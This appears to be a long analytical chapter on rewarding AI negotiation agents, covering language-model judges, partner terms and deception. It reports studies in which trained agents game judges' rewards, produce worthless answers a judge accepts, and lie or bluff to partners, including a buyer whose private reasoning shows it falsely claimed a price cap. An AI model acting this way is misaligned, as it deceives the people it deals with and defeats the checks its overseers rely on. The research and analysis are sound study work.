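The rewards so far are all formulas, but some of what a principal wants is hard to write as one. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) give the example of a salary negotiation, where a working mother who needs a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who wants a good relationship with the company may want a more versatile one. In their method, the user describes the style in words or gives a few examples of it, and a language model decides whether the agent's behavior fits. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

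### From a description to a reward

The user writes the description once, before training. After each negotiation, a program builds a prompt with four parts:

1. a description of the task
2. the user's description of the behavior they want, or examples of it
3. a text version of the negotiation that just ended
4. a question about whether the agent behaved as the user wanted

A short program searches the judge's text reply for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to a reward of 1 or 0. If the program finds neither, training skips that negotiation. Otherwise the agent learns from the reward as it would from any other.

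Suppose the user wants a versatile negotiator and Alice proposes the same split three times. The judge should answer "No", so Alice gets a reward of 0 even if she ends up with 8 points. Her reward depends only on the judge's answer, so her points matter only if the style the user wants depends on them.

### Three tests

Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, as the judge. They could also write most of the objectives they tested as exact rules, which let them check the judge's answers. They measured labeling accuracy (the share of rewards that matched the rule) and agent accuracy (how often the trained agent followed the rule).

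For the ultimatum game and Deal or No Deal, the table compares the language model judge with a small classifier trained on the same examples. For the matrix games, it compares the judge with the same judge without a stated objective.

| Task | Labeling accuracy, judge | Labeling accuracy, alternative | Agent accuracy, judge | Agent accuracy, alternative | Agent accuracy, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
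| Ultimatum game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Deal or No Deal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the ultimatum game, the agent accepted or refused offers on behalf of users. Some users refused any offer below 30% of the money, and others refused any offer below 60%. With ten labeled examples, the judge and the classifier did about equally well. With a single example and a short explanation, the judge stayed accurate and the classifier got worse. Without the explanation, the judge's labeling accuracy fell by an average of 32%.

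One user in this test accepted only an exact 50% split. Kwon and colleagues call this inequity aversion and cite Fehr and Schmidt, but this user's rule is stricter than the Fehr–Schmidt formula. With b below 1, an agent following that formula never refuses an offer that puts it ahead, whereas this user would refuse a 60% share.

The matrix games are one-step games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose between two actions. The judge got only the name of a concept, without examples, and had to pick the outcomes that satisfied it. The concepts were total welfare (joint welfare), equality, "Rawlsian fairness" (the larger minimum) and Pareto-optimality. Agents trained on its answers were always right for total welfare and equality, and right 75% of the time for the other two. They did better than the judge's own 61% because an agent only has to find one correct outcome,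 while a label counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome.

The judge did worse when the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the actions. They suspect its training data included the standard versions of these games.

In Deal or No Deal, Alice trained against Bob, a frozen partner that had learned from human negotiations. The two exchanged moves such as "propose", "insist" and "agree" instead of sentences. For each style, the judge was given three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no answer and a short explanation, but not the exact definitions in the table below. Alice's lead is her points minus Bob's.

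| Style | Definition used to check the judge | Alice's average lead | Share of her messages that were unique | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

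The classifier needed hundreds more examples to match the judge. Kwon and colleagues also varied the prompt for the stubborn style, where the judge's original accuracy was 97%. Accuracy fell to 91% when they replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", and to 93% when they used other example negotiations. It fell furthest, to 79%, when they changed or removed the explanations.

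### Partner terms inside a style

Two of the four styles contain a partner term, although the user never writes a formula. A competitive agent gets 1 if its points exceed its partner's, and a push-over gets 1 if they fall short. Both rewards depend only on who is ahead, so neither gives the agent a reason to create value. In the negotiation over 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls, a push-over Alice would earn 1 for 6–8 or 2–10, and nothing for 7–7 or 8–7. A competitive Alice would earn 1 for 8–7 or the wasteful 8–0.

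The push-over reward can also make an agent sign at a loss. Selling the rice for $0.50, for example, would earn the agent its full reward, because the buyer comes out ahead.

The versatile and stubborn styles don't mention points, but the stubborn agent finished 1.36 points ahead on average and failed to close 18% of its negotiations. A style can change how the two sides divide the points even without a term for the partner's payoff.

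Kwon and colleagues print one negotiation for each style, all over 1 book, 1 hat and 3 balls. The hat was worth 7 points to both Alice and Bob. Only Bob valued the book, at 3 points, and only Alice valued the balls, at 1 point each.

- The versatile Alice made two different proposals and settled for the book and two balls. She scored 2 and Bob scored 7.
- The push-over Alice proposed taking the book and the balls. Bob asked for the book and the hat, and she agreed, for a score of 3–10.
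- The competitive Alice insisted on the hat and all three balls. Bob agreed, and she won 10–3.
- The stubborn Alice kept asking for the hat and one ball while Bob kept asking for the hat. She finally dropped the ball from her demand, but he refused, and both scored zero.

The push-over and competitive deals are both Pareto-optimal with a total of 13, and differ only in who gets the hat. Alice scored 7 points less as a push-over than as a competitive negotiator. The versatile Alice scored even less, and her deal wasted 4 points because each side ended up with an item that only the other valued.

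The researchers report average leads but not Alice's own average points. If closed deals had similar totals under both styles, the push-over earned roughly two to three points less, out of a possible 10, per negotiation than the competitive agent. That estimate includes the 12% of negotiations that the competitive agent failed to close.

### Ten users choose a style

Kwon and colleagues then asked ten people to choose a style for their agent. Four chose styles such as polite, push-over, considerate or compromising, two chose versatile, and four chose styles such as stubborn, competitive or ambitious. Each person picked three example negotiations from a set of ten, said whether Alice showed the chosen style in each, and explained why.

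The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with "Yes" and "No" swapped. On a scale of 1 to 5, the users rated the first agent's match to the style 3.72 on average and the second's 1.56, a statistically significant difference.

This is fairly weak evidence that users got what they wanted, since the comparison was with an agent trained to do the opposite. Kwon and colleagues did not include an agent rewarded for its own points, and the users rated the agents' style, not their deals. The agents also exchanged only moves, not text, so Alice could show politeness only through what she offered or accepted. A user who wanted a courteous agent may have got one that gave points away.

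Researchers can no longer count on access to the original judge, text-davinci-002. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How can I use text-davinci-002 in a Playground (or similar) environment?* gave January 4, 2024 as its shutdown date. OpenAI told developers using its older completion models to switch to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by then. Later negotiation projects have used newer models as judges, often with more detailed scoring instructions.

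### Scoring individual messages

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains agents for social conversations, including negotiations. After a conversation ends, GPT-4o rates how much each message contributed to the agent's goal, from 0 to 1. The researchers multiply that rating by a score for how well the agent achieved its goal, so a message rated 0.5 earns 4.5 if the goal score is 9 out of 10. They also score each message for maintaining the relationship and for seeking knowledge, rescale the scores and take a weighted average.

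The relationship score works as a loose partner term. It does not depend on the partner's payoff, so the agent could raise it by being pleasant to someone who is getting a bad deal. Yu and colleagues valued it highly because it helped the agent achieve its own goal.

They also note that a misleading claim can help win a negotiation. If the judge rates messages by how much they contributed to the goal, such a claim can earn credit. Yu and colleagues argue that using several scores makes the reward harder to game, but a language model produces all the scores, so the same errors may affect all of them.

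### REPO and the hotel calls

*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that phones hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and asks them to lower their room prices. The training method, REPO, combines three signals. A reward model trained on human preferences between pairs of replies gives the main score. A language-model judge deducts points for faults in tone or procedure, and simple rules check for problems such as bad formatting and forbidden internal terms.

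The researchers add the judge's score and the rules' score and limit the sum E to between −100 and 100. The total reward is then

R = R_model × (1 + E/100) if R_model is positive

R = R_model × (1 − E/100) if R_model is negative

If the reward model gives a reply 2 points and the judge deducts 20 because the agent offered a price above the platform's limit, the reward falls to 1.6. If the reward model gives −2, the same deduction lowers the reward to −2.4. A reply with a positive score from the reward model can therefore never earn less than zero, however many faults the judge finds. The training algorithm may still discourage that reply if others score higher.

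The judge's printed instructions give its objective as lowering room prices for the platform's users. The judge deducts 5 points if the agent ignores that a manager is upset, 5 if it fails to push a calm manager for a lower price, and 30 if it treats silence as consent. The manager's feelings thus affect the reward, but the hotel's revenue does not. The deductions also encourage the agent to press calm managers harder than angry ones.

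In one training example, the agent asks for a price of 83 yuan, and the manager asks whether that would leave any profit. In the preferred reply, the agent says that of course it would and proposes 90, while in the rejected reply it only proposes 90. According to its instructions, the agent knows only the current and target prices, so it cannot know whether the hotel would make a profit. The judge's instructions include no deduction for such a claim.

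Three human experts rated 30 conversations, giving REPO an average of 4.63 out of 5 and GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, 4.30. In a live trial of 9,653 customer conversations, hotels agreed to 25.3% of REPO's price requests, compared with 19.3% for the older system. The trial is good evidence that the new agent persuades more managers. But the older system was not a language model trained with another reward, so the trial doesn't show how much the judge contributed. Zeng and colleagues also did not measure how lowering their prices affected the hotels' earnings.

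They report that when they notice the agent gaming the reward, they edit the judge's instructions and continue training. In one case, the agent was supposed to negotiate several prices in a call but negotiated only one. This repair is quick, but it only fixes faults that someone notices.

### Whether two judges agree

*Learning to Negotiate* gives two copies of Qwen3-14B opposing aims, such as minimizing cost and maximizing quality, and seven turns to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed, then scores a written summary of the plan from 0 to 5. The paper also checks this judge against a second one.

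The scoring instructions favor "synthesis", where everyone wins more, over compromise, where everyone loses a little. But in some bargains, such as the haggling over the rice, no synthesis is possible, so an agent could raise its score only by describing an ordinary compromise as something better.

After training, the agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, chose the trained model's solutions over the original's in 57% to 63% of comparisons on conflict resolution. To test the training judge, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 dialogues with the same instructions.

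| Measure | GPT-4o-mini against GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 28% | 91% |
| Within one point | 82% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.17 | 0.93 |

The researchers consider this good enough because the average GPT-5.2 score rose with each step up in the GPT-4o-mini score. They argue that only the ranking matters, since the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem.

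The evidence for that is weak. GPT-5.2 gave an average score of 3.42 to the dialogues that GPT-4o-mini scored 4, and 3.58 to those it scored 5. These two groups made up 80 of the 100 dialogues, so the two judges barely agreed on which of the good solutions were better. The sample also mixed different problems, whereas training depends on ranking attempts at the same problem. The algorithm also uses the distances between scores as well as their order.

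GPT-5.2's high agreement with itself shows that its scores are stable, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. Comparing a judge's scores with people's would be more informative. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) makes this comparison for a judge that scores how harmful a response is. Three of the researchers rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's agreement with them was 0.786, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with one another was 0.807. That result does not carry over to negotiation, where a judge may have to estimate what a deal was worth to each side.

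An accurate judge can still be a poor reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines this distinction by measuring how often a judge tells apart responses to the same query. In *Learning to Negotiate*, about 25% of training attempts taught the model nothing because all eight attempts in their group got the same score. Failed negotiations were easy to distinguish because they scored 0, so part of what the model learned was to reach an agreement, as with the bonuses in the previous section.

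### Pleasing the judge

A judge scores a text, so an agent can raise its reward by making the text read better without improving the deal. In the same deliberation project, GPT-4o-mini was not supposed to count an agreement if one side gave in unwillingly, with a remark such as "fine, whatever", but the agreement could pass if that side gave in cheerfully.

One of the project's test cases concerns a therapist whose client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model proposed persuading the client to come forward, and claimed that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". The original model proposed an anonymous disclosure and made the same promise. The judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the trained model's answer, partly because the original model's answer overpromised by "ensuring" exoneration. It overlooked the same fault in the trained model's answer,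 though both plans depended on the client's cooperation.

The clearest evidence that models learn to exploit judges comes from mathematics. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model with a judge's verdict as its only reward. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:", and the model learned to produce them. In all 12 main runs where this happened, the first trick to dominate the model's answers had the highest product of how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

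Lyu and colleagues had planted these tricks in the model's earlier training data, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps without them. Accuracy alone did not protect a judge, since on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. A negotiation judge that overvalues phrases such as "I understand your concerns" would probably also be easy to exploit, because language models already use such phrases often.

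Some projects avoid the problem by leaving judges out of the reward. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* uses a fixed program to calculate the sellers' reward at the end of each negotiation. It doesn't score individual turns, because a judge or a rule about concessions would build in the strategy that the agent is supposed to discover. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also use rewards that a program can calculate. Such rewards can have gaps too, such as giving the same reward for walking away and signing at a loss, but a designer can find that gap by reading the formula.

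### Leaving "fair" to the judge

If a user asks for a "fair" negotiator, the language model judge has to interpret the word. Formal measures of fairness disagree even on simple cases, such as whether payoffs of 8–7 are better than 7–7. The judge's score might also depend on whether the agent was polite or truthful, or whether the other side seemed satisfied.

In the matrix games, GPT-3 wrongly defined Rawlsian fairness as the least that one player could get while the other tried to maximize its own reward. The correct definition is the outcome that leaves the worse-off player with the most. In the game of Chicken, where the possible payoffs are 2–2, 1–3, 3–1 and 0–0, the correct definition selects 2–2, but GPT-3's leads to a payoff of 1. "Equality" is also risky, even when the judge understands it correctly, because 0–0 satisfies it as well as 2–2 does.

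A judge that sees only the conversation also doesn't know what the items are worth to each side. When Alice asked for the hat and the balls and Bob accepted, neither player made threats or complained, but Bob got nothing of value. To recognize this as unfair, the judge would need both players' values, which a training program has but a real negotiator usually does not.

If the designer can define "fair" exactly and the program knows both payoffs, the program can calculate the reward without a judge. Kwon and colleagues did this for all four styles when they checked the judge's accuracy. A judge is most useful for preferences that nobody can write as a rule, and Kwon and colleagues tested such preferences only in the study with ten users.

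## What partner terms do to deceptive and exploitative tactics

Miceli-Barone and colleagues present a negotiation over a loaf of bread between two copies of Claude Opus 4.7. The seller could get $1.32 for the loaf elsewhere, and the buyer could buy one elsewhere for $2.64. The seller claimed that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", later claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price. An even split of the gain would have set the price at $1.98. If the two would have agreed on that price without the false claims, the claims moved 32 cents from the buyer to the seller.

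The argument that a partner term would prevent this goes as follows:

1. Deceiving a partner pays because it moves points from the partner to the agent.
2. Joint welfare doesn't change when points merely move. The bread deal is worth $1.32 to the two sides together at either price.
3. An agent rewarded for joint welfare therefore has no motive to deceive.

This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that prosocial networks learned to send informative messages and selfish ones did not. But lies don't always benefit the liar, and some that do also raise joint welfare. The argument also assumes that the agent weighs both sides equally, that the reward uses the partner's true payoff, and that an agent with no incentive to lie will stop lying.

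### Whether lying pays

In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the buyer and seller each submit a price and a message at the same time, for up to six rounds. They trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price reaches the seller's. In some conditions only one side knows the other's limit. GPT-5.2 then reads the conversation and both true limits, and scores the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies about its limit) to 4 (helps the other side against its own interest). A score of 2 means the agent kept information to itself without misleading anyone.

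Five models without special training in bargaining scored between 1.01 and 1.26 as the informed side, so they misled their partners often. Game theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gain, but the uninformed side took 58% to 70% of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the informed side conceding towards the other's ambitious opening price. They had no honest version of the informed agents for comparison, so we can't tell whether lying helped a little or not at all.

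*Evolving Deception* (2026) found something similar in bidding contests. Untrained agents deceived by default, at a rate above 0.84. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5 put more deception into its bids (density rose from 0.64 to 0.78), but win rates did not improve.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested 13 models on negotiation exercises from business school courses. Gemini 3 Pro lied about 40% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 34%, while xAI's models lied at rates in the single digits or low double digits. In negotiations over several issues, the model that lied more than its opponent tended to take a larger share of the gain. This is only a correlation, and models that lie more may also bargain better in other ways. When negotiating with copies of themselves, xAI's Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached a higher joint surplus than pairs of business students,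 so lying was not necessary for creating value.

Lying does not reliably win points for an untrained model. Reinforcement learning can change this, because it strengthens whichever lies work on the training partner.

### When the partner counts for less than the agent

If the reward gives the agent's points a weight of 1 and the partner's points a weight of β, moving a point from the partner to the agent raises the reward by 1 − β. The incentive to take points from the partner disappears only when β reaches 1.

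The risk of losing the deal matters too. Suppose the bread seller can either take a certain $1.98 or tell a lie that brings $2.30 if the buyer believes it and loses the deal otherwise. The table shows how much a successful lie adds to the reward, and how likely the lie must be to succeed before it is worth trying.

| β | Extra reward if the lie works | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.32 | 67% |
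| 0.25 | $0.24 | 77% |
| 0.5 | $0.16 | 86% |
| 1 | $0 | 100% |

A partner term therefore also makes the agent more careful with lies that could end the negotiation. At β = 1, any risk that a lie will end the negotiation is a reason to be honest, which is slightly stronger than the conclusion of the three-step argument.

In training, though, a weight just below 1 can have much less effect than the table suggests. Many recent algorithms, including the one Bergemann and colleagues used, compare each attempt at a negotiation with its group's average, and often also divide by the group's spread. If every attempt closes a deal over a fixed total S, the reward is βS + (1 − β)R_own. Subtracting the average removes βS, which is the same for every attempt, and dividing by the spread cancels the factor 1 − β. The agent then gets the same training signal from β = 0.9 as from β = 0. Miceli-Barone and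 colleagues replace the rewards with their ranks before this step, which has the same effect. In a price negotiation, a partner term below 1 can therefore change what the agent learns only through the attempts that fail to close.

The effect on deception of the fairness term that Chawla and colleagues used depends on whether the agent is ahead. With a = b = 0.75, moving one point from the partner to the agent changes the reward by 1 − 2b = −0.5 when the agent is ahead, so a lie that widens its lead lowers its reward. When the agent is behind, the same point adds 1 + 2a = 2.5, compared with 1 under an own-utility reward. An agent that believes it is losing therefore has a stronger motive to deceive with this term than without it, and in Deal or No Deal it can't see its partner's points to check.

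Sunder and colleagues rewarded each prosocial agent for its own points as long as the contract was Pareto-optimal and both sides gained. If an agent lies to move from one such contract to another that gives it more points, its reward includes the full gain.

### Lies that raise joint welfare

If a lie gains the agent g points and loses the partner l points, it raises the agent's reward whenever g is greater than βl. With β = 1, a lie still raises the reward if it increases the two parties' combined points.

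Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. Bob is holding out for the hat and one ball, which would give him 8 points and Alice 6. Alice falsely tells him that the hat is worth 7 to her as well, so she deserves all the balls for giving it up. If he believes her and agrees, she gets 8 points and he gets 7. Bob loses a point because of the lie, but joint welfare rises from 14 to 15, so the joint-welfare reward is higher when Alice lies.

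Partner terms can increase the reward for lies that close deals. Suppose the bread buyer is about to leave, and the seller invents another customer to hurry the buyer into signing at $1.98. The seller's agent gets $0.66 for this lie under an own-utility reward and $1.32 under a joint-welfare reward. The buyer is better off too, so some people may not mind this deception. But the seller often doesn't know the buyer's limit, and the same pressure could push a buyer into a deal at a loss.

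### When the reward relies on the partner's word

A training simulation specifies what each item is worth to both sides, but a system that learns from real deals usually has only what the partner said or a rating the partner gave afterwards.

An agent can raise that kind of reward by changing what the partner believes about the goods. Suppose Alice convinces Bob that the two worthless books are collectors' editions, and he reports that each is worth 4 points to him. The reward would score the deal that left him with nothing of value as 8–8, for a total of 16, above the best true total of 15. The partner term would reward the deception it was supposed to discourage. A reward from a language model that reads only the conversation has the same weakness, since a deceived partner sounds as satisfied as one who got a good deal.

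### Lying without a motive

If an honest message and a lie earn the same reward, training favors neither, so an agent that already tends to mislead partners may continue to.

The severity of this problem depends on where the habits come from. The 2017 agents learned to imitate people who were generally honest. Current language models are first trained on a much wider range of text, and several studies have found that they often deceive without being trained to.

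*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game announced they would do next with what they did. The announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. Most of the increase came from agents that announced an attack on one target and attacked another. The paper concludes that models may misrepresent their intentions even without an explicit incentive.

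Agents that weren't trained or told to deceive can still have a motive to do so. An agent that plans to attack has an obvious reason to hide it, and agents in bidding contests are trying to win. An agent that changed its mind would also count as a liar. These studies show that deception doesn't require special training or instructions, but not that it would continue once the agent had nothing to gain. Testing that would require training models on joint welfare and then checking whether they still make false claims.

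### What training on own profit does

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, using its own share of the gain as the reward. They trained a buyer against a frozen seller, a seller against a frozen buyer, and a single model that played both roles against itself. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit the size of each update. The table shows how each agent changed from the untrained model in the condition it trained in. Prices and payoffs are fractions of the available gain.

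| Trained agent | Price shift in its favor | Own payoff | Its honesty score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on a typical deal. The seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points. Its own payoff rose by 0.18 while the buyer's fell by 0.66, so a reward with a partner weight above about 0.28 would have scored it below the untrained seller. The GRPO seller's partner lost 0.51, and the weight would have had to exceed about 0.6 to do the same there. A partner weight well below 1 would therefore have penalized both outcomes, though a seller trained with that weight might have learned another way to take money from the buyer.

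When one model learned both roles against itself, the price moved in the seller's favor and fewer deals closed. When only the buyer knew both limits, the CISPO version captured 83% of the available gain, compared with 90% for the untrained model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that total welfare fell by up to 0.14 in tests of the jointly trained models.

There is fairly good evidence that profit training made the models less honest, but some of the drop may come from the measurement. When the researchers used raw rewards instead of ranks, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved, to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's stayed at 0.30. The scores of the sellers who faced the trained buyers also fell by about 0.1 in some conditions, even though those sellers were untrained.

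The judge may also have counted hard bargaining as dishonesty. In a printed negotiation over salt, the jointly trained seller wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. The buyer's limit was $6.17, but they settled at $6.50, and the judge gave the seller's honesty a 0. The seller's opening message makes no claim about its limit, so either it lied outright in the second and last round or the judge was reacting to the price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the language stayed bland while the offers became extreme, and a check for false statements could miss this tactic.

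*EvoEmo* (2025) describes a similar result from a different method, an evolutionary procedure that selects emotional tactics for price negotiations. The paper attributes the sellers' manipulative tactics to a payoff that counts only the final price and barely penalizes how the seller gets it. It says honest, cooperative bargaining can also lead to good outcomes, but the procedure finds mild deception and psychological pressure more easily.

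### How much of the gain came from the partner

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* shows that the same own-utility reward can lead to very different amounts of exploitation. The researchers trained sellers of several sizes on contracts with 7 to 10 issues and tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two models it had not encountered in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They varied the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step. The table shows changes from the untrained seller in negotiations that both the trained and untrained sellers closed, on a scale where 0 is a side's worst possible contract and 1 is its best. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

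| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12B | standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B | standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12B | tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3B | ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

At the standard rate, 88% of the 12B seller's gain and 93% of the 31B seller's came out of the buyer's payoff. At the tripled rate, the shares fell to 55% and 48%. The 31B seller gained almost the same amount at both rates, 0.078 at the standard rate and 0.080 at the tripled rate, but it raised joint welfare eight times as much at the tripled rate. A joint-welfare reward would have strongly favored the tripled-rate seller.

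The seller in the last row gained exactly what its buyers lost. It did much better against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same model family as the seller's training partners, than against Claude Sonnet 5, so it had probably learned habits that worked especially well on that family.

The larger sellers learned to name contract terms in their first message. At the tripled rate, the 31B seller named at least one term there in 99.7% of negotiations, compared with 26% before training. Its openings covered 69% of the contract's terms on average and would have been worth 0.757 to it if the buyer had accepted them unchanged. Language models tend to favor the first proposal they receive, and earlier work found that their agreements follow the opening offer. Taking advantage of a partner's readiness to concede in this way would be exploitation, even without a false statement. It is unclear whether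 the openings caused the gains. Each seller had only one training run, so some of the differences between rates may be chance.

### A buyer that learned to bluff

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer learned to bargain over products from Amazon against a frozen copy of the same 30-billion-parameter model. Its reward was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It got zero for walking away and −1 for offering more than its budget. The researchers describe four phases:

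- In the first 12 training steps, the buyer learned to open with very low offers.
- Between steps 12 and 20, sellers kept refusing, negotiations grew longer, and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point.
- Between steps 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals.
- From step 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of deals, which the researchers attribute to better persuasion.

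After training, the buyer's share of the gain in closed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and its agreement rate rose from 73% to 92%. In a price negotiation, joint welfare depends only on whether the two sides trade, so own-utility training probably raised joint welfare here, even though the buyer took most of the gain.

The researchers tracked five measures during training, none of them about honesty, but a pair of printed transcripts shows what "persuasion" could involve. The cologne for sale cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer offered $50 and then $56, which it truthfully called "my max budget". The seller accepted $56, so the buyer gained nothing.

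The trained buyer opened at $10, said it was "really tight on budget", and moved to $25. When the seller asked for $35, the buyer noted in its private reasoning that $35 was still under its budget. It then offered $30 and wrote, "I can go no higher." In its private reasoning, the seller took this false claim as a real cap. It accepted, and the buyer kept $26 of the $32.76 gain.

This is stronger evidence of deception than the 2017 transcript with the worthless items, because the hidden reasoning shows that the agent knew it could pay more. But it is only one example, and the frozen seller also bluffed, claiming that it couldn't go below $30. Training may have taught the buyer to bluff more effectively without making it bluff more often.

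The researchers also tested the buyer against a seller instructed to act desperate and beg for a better price. The trained buyer took 70% of the gain in closed deals, while a GPT-5.4 buyer took 42%. The researchers call the restraint of general-purpose models in this test "artificial empathy" and treat it as a weakness. A partner term would reward some of that restraint, so whether it is a flaw depends on whether the buyer's principal cares what happens to the seller.

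### Experiments with and without a partner term

Very few experiments have compared the tactics of agents trained with and without a partner term. The table lists the ones that come closest.

| Experiment | Reward with a partner or shared term | What the researchers measured | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | sum of both sides' points | messages GPT-4 flagged as false or inconsistent | 4% | 6% |
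| Wang and colleagues | one reward shared by salesperson and customer | rate of false claims | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Chawla and colleagues | Fehr–Schmidt utility | human partner's points | 5.73 | 5.16 |
| Sunder and colleagues | own points, for efficient deals only | human partner's score | 0.57–0.62 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Cao and colleagues | sum of both sides' points | how often a probe could read the second network's values from the messages | 81% | 25% |

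Only the first two studies counted false statements, and neither is a good test of the motive argument. Liao and colleagues paid people by the joint score, so their cooperative model never faced anyone with opposing interests. Wang and colleagues gave both of their models a reward other than joint welfare.

Chawla and colleagues and Sunder and colleagues both found that human partners got more from agents with a partner term. The agents may have conceded sooner, been more honest, or both, but neither project measured lying. Sunder's agents exchanged only lists of clauses, so they could not make false statements in words.

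No study appears to have trained an agent with a partner term and then measured how often it lied to someone bargaining for themselves. The claim that partner terms reduce deception therefore rests almost entirely on the argument about motives. That argument covers only lies by the agent with the term, not lies told to it, such as a partner misstating the rules.

### Penalizing deception directly

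A partner term lowers the agent's reward for its partner's losses, whether or not the agent lied. If the cologne buyer had got the same $30 price by saying only "I'd like to pay $30", a partner term would have given the same reward. A penalty for deception instead lowers the reward for false statements and doesn't affect honest hard bargaining.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model with this kind of penalty. They measure deception by how far the listener's beliefs move from the truth:

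M = (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖) / n

Here φ is a list of true facts, each coded as 1 or 0, and b_0 and b_n are the listener's beliefs at the start and after the speaker's n messages. The bars denote the sum of the errors over all the facts. A language model estimates the beliefs from the conversation. Across 60 conversations, this measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the four alternatives tested.

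Suppose a house has five features and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each, for a total error of 2.5. The seller then uses two messages to convince the buyer, falsely, that there is a garage. The total error rises to 3, so M is 0.25. If the seller uses two more messages to tell the truth about the other four features, the error falls to 1 and M is −0.375. The seller now scores as helpful, even though the buyer still believes there is a garage. A designer who uses this measure as a penalty would have to make sure that true statements can't offset an important lie.

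Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks, including Deal or No Deal, but trained with the penalty on only one, in which a seller persuades a buyer to visit a house. Average deception was lowest in Deal or No Deal, which they attribute to the models playing it badly. The table shows house-task results for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. KTO and PPO are training algorithms.

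| Version | Task reward | Deception (M, rescaled to 0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, deception penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, deception penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO model deceived 77.6% less than the standard assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues say performance did not suffer significantly, although the task reward fell by a quarter. The honesty penalty may not have caused this drop, because the model trained only for task reward ended with a reward just as low. Imitating filtered conversations halved the deception with almost no loss in performance. Instructing a model to be honest was unreliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a deception score of 0.75 when told to be truthful, compared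 with 0.67 without the instruction.

The experiment is good evidence that training can reduce a listener's false beliefs, but a negotiator's limit, unlike a house's features, may need to stay private. This formula rewards an agent for making its partner's beliefs more accurate. The untrained cologne buyer that revealed its $56 budget would have scored well, and its principal would have paid the full $56. For bargaining, a designer could count only movements away from the truth, so that the agent could keep its limit private but would be penalized for misstating it.

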